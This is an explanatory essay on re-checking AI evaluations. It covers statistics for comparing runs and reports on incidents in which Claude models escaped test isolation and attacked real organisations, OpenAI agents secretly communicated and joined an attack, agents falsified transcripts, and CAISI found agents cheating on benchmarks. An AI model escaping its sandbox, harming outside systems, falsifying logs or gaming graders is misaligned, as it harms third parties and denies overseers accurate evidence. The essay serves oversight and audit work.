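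Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 62% of 200 questions correctly. To retrace the score, a reviewer has to check that the 200 transcripts come from the named test, and test names can be vague. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" to a result that the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported for one part of a version called MATH-500.

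If a fixed program marks the answers, recomputing the score from the saved answers should give exactly 62%, and any difference points to an error in the code or the records. If the whole evaluation is run again and gives 57%, how worrying the drop is depends on what has changed since the first run and how much the score varies between identical runs.

### How often outsiders succeed

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments on large language models. They started with 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. They could get only five of the 18 to run. They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study. They fully reproduced none of the five, partly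 reproduced two and failed to reproduce three.

Five papers are too few to give a precise rate. Even if they were a random sample, zero successes in five would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. There is stronger evidence that outsiders couldn't attempt a fair re-run for 64 of the 69 papers.

Some of the gaps were very large. One paper reported that a model correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages, but 95% of the re-run results fell between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper had named the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either of these, or a mistake in the original, could have caused the gap. In another paper, a method of writing prompts had improved summaries of computer code. In the re-run, it still helped slightly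 with Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP, which reverses part of the paper's conclusion.

Older work on AI research in general found higher rates. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce 22 highly cited studies and succeeded fully with six and partly with five. They had at least partial success with 86% of the studies that shared both code and data, but with only 33% of those that shared data alone. Even shared code often fails. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of AI tools that check software for security flaws, got 10 of 18 published packages to run to completion, allowing small repairs to the software setup, though a package that finishes may still give a different result.

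Missing documentation is the main obstacle to reproducing the scores that developers and leaderboards publish. Reuel and colleagues gathered 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. They grouped these into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring method. In 96.5% of the combinations, the record lacked at least one of the few settings they consider the minimum for a re-run. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum answer length from 95.6%. The check is lenient, since it doesn't cover hardware or random seeds.

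Developers documented their tests less completely than outsiders documented theirs. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6%. The median benchmark had 10.7% of a 28-field form filled in. These figures cover only the records that Reuel and colleagues collected, so some settings may appear to be missing because a developer published them only in a separate document, where a determined reviewer could sometimes find them.

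### Why the score changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually picks each one at random from the likely candidates. A different choice early on can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for AI agents to fix. Each of 12 combinations of model, temperature and agent software ran on the full set ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, which is at least as large as many published improvements, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

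Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run broke the program, and the second fixed the problem. A reviewer who chooses temperature zero to make a test repeatable may also be testing a much weaker configuration. One model solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero.

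Bjarnason and colleagues used three open models that are well behind today's best, but better models aren't necessarily more consistent. Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025, in more than 500 benchmark runs. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily but reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved only marginally.

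The variation at temperature zero comes largely from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds each sum back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

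Other customers' traffic can therefore affect the answer to a reviewer's question. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all the answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the new version took 42 to 55 seconds to do work that had taken 26.

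Hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the models always choosing the most likely token. With numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, one small model's score on a 30-question mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. Much of this variation is due to the test being short, since each question is worth 3.3 points. On a longer set of mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the standard deviation to zero on the contest and 0.12 points on the longer test, but doubled the memory and time required.

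Companies also change models without announcing it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one company). They sent each endpoint the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and none on the 19 run by OpenAI. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models whose weights (the numbers that define a model) anyone can download.

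No company confirmed a change. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but a reviewer would need to know about either kind of change. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in a compliance document may not be the one customers now use. The monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, so reviewers have little reason to skip it where a service reveals the probabilities. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) demonstrates another method on 131 endpoints.

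When a company withdraws a model, no one can re-run an evaluation of it unless someone kept the weights. Angermeir and colleagues list withdrawn models as an obstacle for five of the 18 papers they examined. Most of one paper's experiments had used a model that OpenAI no longer offered, so Angermeir's team could repeat only the parts that used a later model.

The grader can change too. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models mark 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same companies. In all five, the newer model was systematically harsher or more lenient on the same essays, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One grader became unavailable during the study. Newer graders aren't reliably better, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain from one release to the next in a series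 of commercial models.

Stored answers let a reviewer separate a change in the grader from a change in the model. Suppose an AI grader scored the original run at 62%, and a newer version scores the re-run at 57%. The reviewer then runs the newer grader on the original answers and gets 59%. The change of grader accounts for three points of the five-point drop, and the new answers account for the other two. This works even if the company has withdrawn the old grader.

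Results can also vary when a test uses live websites or outside services. One of the 18 papers that Angermeir and colleagues examined depended on an outside service that had closed, and four of the 18 security packages needed outside services or data that the reviewers' installation did not supply. A test that stops working is easy to notice, but if an agent has to find a product's price and the shop changes it, the test may keep running and mark a correct answer as wrong.

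### What should count as agreement?

When exact repetition is impossible, the reviewer needs a rule that allows for chance. Angermeir and colleagues counted a figure as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of their re-run results. A figure from a noisy test passes more easily than one from a stable test. One paper's figure of 75.2% passed because the re-runs gave anything from 53.1% to 81.5%. Another paper's score of 0.881 failed because the re-runs, though all close to it, fell between 0.896 and 0.902.

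In the 200-question example, the model got 124 answers right the first time and 114 the second. If the reviewer treats the runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of a gap produced by chance, is:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 200) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The five-point fall is about one standard error, which is unremarkable. But much of that standard error comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and both runs used the same questions. A paired comparison removes this variation by looking only at the questions where the outcome changed.

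Suppose the model lost 20 answers it had previously got right and gained 10 it had got wrong. If nothing had changed except luck, each of those 30 questions would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is the same as the chance of getting at most 10 heads or at most 10 tails in 30 tosses of a coin:

2 × [C(30, 0) + C(30, 1) + … + C(30, 10)] / 2^30 ≈ 0.10

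This p-value is stronger evidence of a fall than the value of about 0.31 from the separate-sample comparison, but it is still above the usual cut-off of 0.05. If instead 10 answers had changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the scores would still be 62% and 57%, but the p-value would be about 0.002. The reviewer therefore needs the result for each question as well as the totals.

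A large number of changed answers isn't alarming in itself. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on testing coding agents, ran the same model five times with the same settings. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test items passed in some runs and failed in others. Results for each item can also show that a gap between two setups is concentrated in one task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one setup led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks and by 0.300 on a single task.

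A p-value of 0.10 doesn't establish that the two runs agree, because a small enough re-run will almost never show a significant difference. Suppose the reviewer repeats only 20 of the questions, and the model gets five wrong that it previously got right and one right that it previously got wrong. Its score falls by 20 percentage points, but the p-value is 0.22. If "no significant difference" counted as agreement, a developer could pass the re-check by paying for a re-run with fewer questions.

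To show agreement, the reviewer has to rule out a difference large enough to matter. This requires an equivalence margin, the largest difference the reviewer would treat as unimportant, such as five points in either direction. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change and accept agreement only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This is equivalent to two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% error rate.

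The re-run in the paired example was inconclusive. The standard error is √(30 − 10²/200) / 200, or 2.7 points, so the 90% interval runs from a fall of 9.5 points to a fall of 0.5. That extends well past five points, so the reviewer can't claim agreement. The reviewer can't claim a difference either, because the test for a difference uses a 95% interval, which runs from a fall of 10.3 points to a rise of 0.3 and so includes zero.

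The margin should depend on the decision the score is used for. If a customer requires at least 60%, a fall from 62% to 57% would matter, and the margin can't be more than two points. If the score measures safety, the reviewer may care only about a fall. The reviewer shouldn't widen the margin because the test is noisy, since that would reward poor tests. The reviewer should also date the margin, because someone who chooses it after seeing the 57% can always make it wide enough to include that score.

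Sunkavalli fixed such a margin before collecting any data. He predicted that new versions of a grader would become harsher or more lenient, but that their agreement with human markers would change by no more than 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The prediction failed because agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons.

### How many runs are enough?

A strict margin requires more data than most published tests provide. The table gives the approximate chance that the reviewer can show agreement, assuming that the model hasn't changed and that, as in the example, about 15% of the 200 answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next.

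| Runs of the 200 questions | Margin of five points | Margin of three points |
|---|---|---|
| One original run and one re-run | 14% | 0% |
| One original run and any number of re-runs | At most 65% | 0% |
| Three original runs and three re-runs | 87% | 20% |
| Eight original runs and eight re-runs | Over 99% | 85% |

If the developer ran the test only once, chance variation in that run limits what anyone can establish later, however much the reviewer spends. The developer therefore has to plan for the re-check when first running the test.

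These figures apply to the 200 questions themselves. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the publication NIST AI 800-3 (2026), distinguishes this "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy", which is how well the model would do on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

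With enough runs, a reviewer can measure benchmark accuracy as precisely as needed. Extra runs help less with generalized accuracy, where improving precision eventually requires more questions. With one run each and a five-point margin, the reviewer would need about 514 questions for an 80% chance of showing agreement in generalized accuracy if the model is unchanged. NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. This method often gives narrower error bars but relies on more assumptions.

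Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. Some leaderboards already require repeated runs. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents, requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

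The cost of repeating an evaluation varies greatly. Angermeir and colleagues paid about $30 to $40 to repeat each of four studies 30 times, but about $30 for each repetition of the code translation study. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens, which few reviewers could afford for a routine check. When money is short, running every question a few times is usually more useful than running a few questions many times, because the result still covers the whole test.

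### What the other remedies cost

A fixed model version is the easiest remedy for the developer's customers. The company serving the model gives it a dated name and promises not to change it. Angermeir and colleagues quote such a promise from OpenAI, which is consistent with the lack of suspected changes on its 19 endpoints. But someone has to record the dated name, and ten of the 18 papers' code packages didn't specify one. The company also has to keep hardware available for old versions, and it can't correct a safety flaw in a fixed version without breaking its promise. It can still withdraw the model.

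Preserving a model's weights makes it possible to rerun an evaluation after the developer withdraws the model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Running it requires much more expensive hardware, and the reviewer also needs the original software and number format. If the model is commercial, every extra copy could be stolen. The developer could instead keep the weights and run the reviewer's questions on request, but the reviewer would then need assurance that the developer had loaded the right file.

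Storing a model's outputs costs little, and they remain useful even if nothing else from the evaluation survives, although they can't show how the model would answer today. If a test uses websites, the developer can also make it repeatable by saving copies of the pages and replaying them, but an agent that does well on the saved pages may do poorly on the current ones.

Every new version of a grader should mark the same fixed set of answers before anyone relies on it. In Sunkavalli's study, re-marking 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores if the new grader is only harsher or more lenient, marking all the old answers again if it ranks them differently, and not using it if it can no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

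Clear instructions help as well. In *ReproBridge*, researchers turned what they had learned while repeating an experiment into installation steps, launch scripts and notes on corrections. With these packages, four AI agents reproduced 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points more of the results and spent 16.8% to 23.7% less on model use. Someone still has to do the difficult first reproduction before such a package can be written.

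### Should outside bodies run all the comparisons?

These remedies don't make two developers' scores comparable if the developers ran different tests. OpenAI has reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while others used all 500. If a model solved 300 of the 500 tasks and failed all 23 omitted ones, leaving those out would raise its score from 60% to 62.9%. Anthropic averaged its results over 25 trials for one model and five for a later one. Both practices may be reasonable, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell whether a higher one comes from a better model or a different procedure.

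An outside body with no product to promote could run every model with the same questions, tools, settings and number of trials, and keep the questions private. Independent crash tests for cars work roughly this way, and their organisers say clearly when a change to the test means old and new ratings can't be compared.

The public record gives this proposal some support. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. In the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 (51.9%). Among all pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% differed by that much. The 5% threshold doesn't allow for chance, so some of these gaps may be no larger than those between two runs by the same organisation.

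Developers train models to work with particular tools, so a uniform setup may understate what a model can do for customers. The outside body could test each model with both the uniform setup and those tools and report two scores, at roughly twice the cost. It would also need access to the model before release and a way to confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer sells. If developers pay for the tests, the body may become reluctant to offend them.

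A weakness of the proposal is that if only one body ran the comparisons, its mistakes would affect every model's score, and there would be no second result to expose them. It would be better for an outside body to run the standard comparison while developers continue to publish their own results question by question, so that others can see where the two sets differ.

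## What happened when past AI evaluations were re-examined?

In July 2026, Anthropic re-examined more than 140,000 finished AI evaluations to check whether one control, isolation from the internet, had worked. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can carry out cyberattacks, and usually gives them practice targets on a set of computers with no outside connection. Each test run is one completed control, and its transcript is evidence of whether the computers stayed isolated.

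On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on July 23. It saw signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. On July 30, Anthropic reported that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs it searched. In four of those six runs, the models attacked the same organisation.

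Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company whose test environments it was using, knew this. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions either. The earliest attack took place in April, so proof that the control had failed existed for about three months before anyone looked for it.

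Routine checks had not found the problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but afterwards generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. An ordinary-sized random sample would almost certainly have missed all six bad runs.

### The transcripts the first search missed

The July search was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed while they were assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The models in those tests had also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three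 months earlier than any the company had known about.

Anthropic then searched far more widely.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and the logs of helper agents | The same four incidents, and no other case as severe |

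The first error was therefore in the population. The July reviewers missed the fourth incident because its transcript was not among those they searched. The wider search found no equally severe case that they had overlooked in the transcripts they did search.

Anthropic's definition of the July population made this kind of error likely. It searched the runs in which it believed internet access was possible, but it was conducting the review because such beliefs had proved unreliable. As with a list of leavers compiled by the IT department, starting from an independent record of every run would have been safer, with a run excluded only if there was evidence that it had no internet access. Anthropic found the gap by accident, because it had to prepare the records for someone else.

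The wider search largely avoided this problem. It first scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that were flagged. The search could still miss an attack if the connection left no visible trace or if Claude failed to recognise the attack.

Finding no other case as severe also doesn't show that the isolation always held. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used without compromising any outside system. Each was a failure of the control, even though it did no harm outside. The seven harmful runs include only the worst consequences, so the isolation itself could have failed at a much higher rate.

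A reviewer also has to decide which cases the control applies to. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The incident was serious, but it was not a failure of isolation because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic left the incident out of the assessment and plans to examine it separately.

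Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs. If testers keep a dated record of each check, reviewers can later sample those records instead of working out from transcripts whether a connection was open.

### From an operational failure to misaligned behaviour

Anthropic also changed its mind about what the incidents meant. In July, it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fault lay mostly in the test setup rather than the models' behaviour. Its main evidence was the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. By August 31, the company no longer thought the problem was only operational. On September 9, it named two forms of misaligned behaviour.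 One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

The record of what the models had done to the three organisations was the same in September as in July, but Anthropic had moved from retracing their actions to re-running the models. It used a method called resampling on the models from the first three incidents. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in an old transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence shown to it, and see whether it acts differently.

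The results were most worrying for Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package on a public registry. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. As in a blind re-check, the researchers also showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

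In July, the company had been somewhat optimistic because an unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. When researchers resampled that transcript, the model continued the attack on most other attempts, so the single original run had made it look safer than it was.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded better to the edits. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

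These re-runs are better evidence than the models' own explanations because they show what a model does when the facts change, but they don't establish what the models "believed". Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5's internal workings found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state, and its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent. The model admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic still thinks its own false statement about internet access contributed to the behaviour.

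Tests on newer models are harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, and in this case they were right. Such a test therefore doesn't show how often they would attack a real system.

Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude said, and attributes the mistake to its wish to publish quickly. The affected organisations needed the facts of the intrusion quickly, but they did not need a theory of its cause, so the July announcement could have left the cause open.

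Anthropic's view of the fourth incident is still preliminary. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the company is less concerned about this one, partly because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task before attacking. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it said 79% of the time that the target was built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that it was a real machine that was still part of the exercise. The company was misled in July by the same kind of evidence.

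METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

So far, the revised explanation of the incidents comes only from Anthropic, though METR has published other work on the company in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's own August report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report from November 5 on a different subject and notes that it is separate from the investigation of the incidents. METR staff have also had standing access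 to Anthropic's systems since October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

METR has also re-examined its own tests. On August 31, METR (2026) announced that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account.

### What METR could check at OpenAI

METR has finished an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its test from one another and from the outside world, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

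The investigators' conclusions depended heavily on which transcripts they had. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was useful for finding attackers, but it was a poor way to learn what the other agents were doing. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts for the third visit. It used a simpler rule this time, selecting the runs that had used the agents' main message board during the week in question. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators substantially revised their report after each of the later visits.

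To test whether the larger set was also complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from a separate copy of the message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if every message in it were traced, up to 3% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set. Many of the transcripts were missing small portions, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

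The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was small.

The investigators could not re-run the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. According to the company, its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't change the evidence in front of a model and see whether it still attacked, as Anthropic later did. Their account of the agents' motives rests mostly on written reasoning and messages. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted model, someone may be able to test that account later.

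OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven agreed questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. These did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The company could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The report is good evidence about one attack but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI's models usually behave.

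The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 hours for each transcript and almost 100 working years for all of them. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly.

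The investigators caught several mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries could make a deceptive act seem innocent. About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them, though they saw no instance of this.

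These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. When a script counts messages or matches them to transcripts, a person can verify the result. An explanation of why hundreds of agents joined an attack is much harder to verify when an AI model chose and summarised the examples.

### Scores earned by cheating

A re-examination can also show that a score is wrong even though no real system was harmed. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the transcripts of its past agent evaluations for cheating. In some cases, agents had found the answer somewhere they weren't supposed to look, and in others they had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. CAISI found successful cheating on three tests.

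| Test | Tasks | How the agent got the pass | Where CAISI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40 | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | Three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 498 | Looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the repair | Two cases for o3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Wrote code that passed the checks without properly fixing the fault | Five cases for o4-mini |
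| CVE-Bench (attacks using a named software flaw) | 15 | Caused the required damage without using the named flaw | Several tasks, across at least five models |

To find the problem, a reviewer had to read how the agent reached its answer. Retracing or recomputing these scores would not have revealed it, because the transcripts were genuine and the grader would have returned the same pass each time.

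A false pass raises the score more on a test with fewer tasks. On a test with 15 tasks, a single one adds almost seven percentage points. Five false passes out of 498 raised o4-mini's result on SWE-bench Verified by one point, which is within the normal variation between runs. Chance variation averages out over repeated runs, but this kind of cheating doesn't, because it only raises the score.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models read each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating. This makes false accusations unlikely, but CAISI acknowledges that the tool may have missed some cheating, so the counts are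 best read as minimums. Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

Copying the answer to a hacking puzzle doesn't show that a model can hack, so the score is misleading even if no rule forbade copying. In some of these cases, CAISI had not told the agents that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online, or that they had to use the named flaw on CVE-Bench. It has since added both rules. Their absence matters when judging whether a model was dishonest, because a model can't disobey an instruction it never received.

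The review also showed that CAISI had let agents use the internet during SWE-bench Verified so that they could install software, while other evaluators had run the test offline. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI learned of this difference by reading transcripts that the others had published, because the test's documentation did not clearly specify whether agents should have internet access. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline and limits internet access in its cybersecurity tests to software installation and a list of approved sites.

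Published transcripts have helped outsiders make similar checks. SWE-bench keeps logs of the results submitted to its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could find later fixes in a project's version history, they checked those logs to see how much the loophole had affected earlier scores.

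## Who should do the re-check, and can AI agents do it?

Outsiders could check the SWE-bench scores because the logs were public. Most evidence about completed controls is private, so the organisation that holds it usually decides who may see it. The main candidates to do the re-check are the control's owner, an internal auditor, an outside auditor the organisation pays, and a public inspector.

| Re-checker | Access | Skill | Cost | Incentive |
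|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control's owner | Sees everything | Knows the system best, but may repeat their own mistake | Low | Wants the control to pass |
| Internal audit | Sees nearly everything, including records that can't leave the building | Knows the organisation, but may lack specialists | Moderate | Independent of the control's staff, but has the same employer |
| Paid outside auditor | Sees what the contract allows | Varies widely, as the benefit-plan audits showed | High | Wants to keep the client |
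| Public inspector | Can often demand records, but may see only the auditor's file | Has seen many organisations' work | High, but the public or the industry pays | Doesn't need the client's goodwill, but may face political pressure |

An organisation can use more than one re-checker. In the account-closure example, the IT department could re-check all 300 closures and internal audit could re-check a random 54. The outside auditor could then re-check ten of those 54 and ten others. Repeating ten cases tests internal audit's verdicts, and adding ten new ones stops the IT department from preparing only the files internal audit chose.

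### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far an audit's conclusions depend on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; the conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all these developers |
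| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more private information and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | No longer the company's basic honesty, because the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

For the foreseeable future, an auditor could follow the proposal faithfully and still accept well-made false transcripts. Brundage and colleagues want developers, governments and philanthropists to fund research and trials that would make the top two levels possible.

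They also want rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do.

A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would inspect the auditors' work. The government would approve its standards, and the body could punish poor auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. It would probably share some of the PCAOB's problems, such as files that don't show whether the underlying result was right and suspicions that inspectors have become lenient. It would still be useful, because neither a developer nor its chosen auditor has much reason to publicise a weak audit.

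Some of the paper's 40-odd contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but it doesn't weaken the argument for independent checks.

### What METR can see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is among the most developed examples of outside access. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of those reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

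For the March review, METR read the full report, including five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found weak reasoning behind several of the supporting claims. It thought all five redactions protected Anthropic from real harm without hiding much that the public needed, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage.

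The private answers are harder for an outsider to assess than the redactions. METR reduced one concern about the model's training from "significant" to "minor" after Anthropic described extra scans and a human review. It dropped another when Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic also told METR that one of its published experiments had methodological problems. Readers can see that these exchanges changed METR's assessment, but they can't check whether the answers justified the changes.

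Having access has not stopped METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that another section of Anthropic's reporting, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

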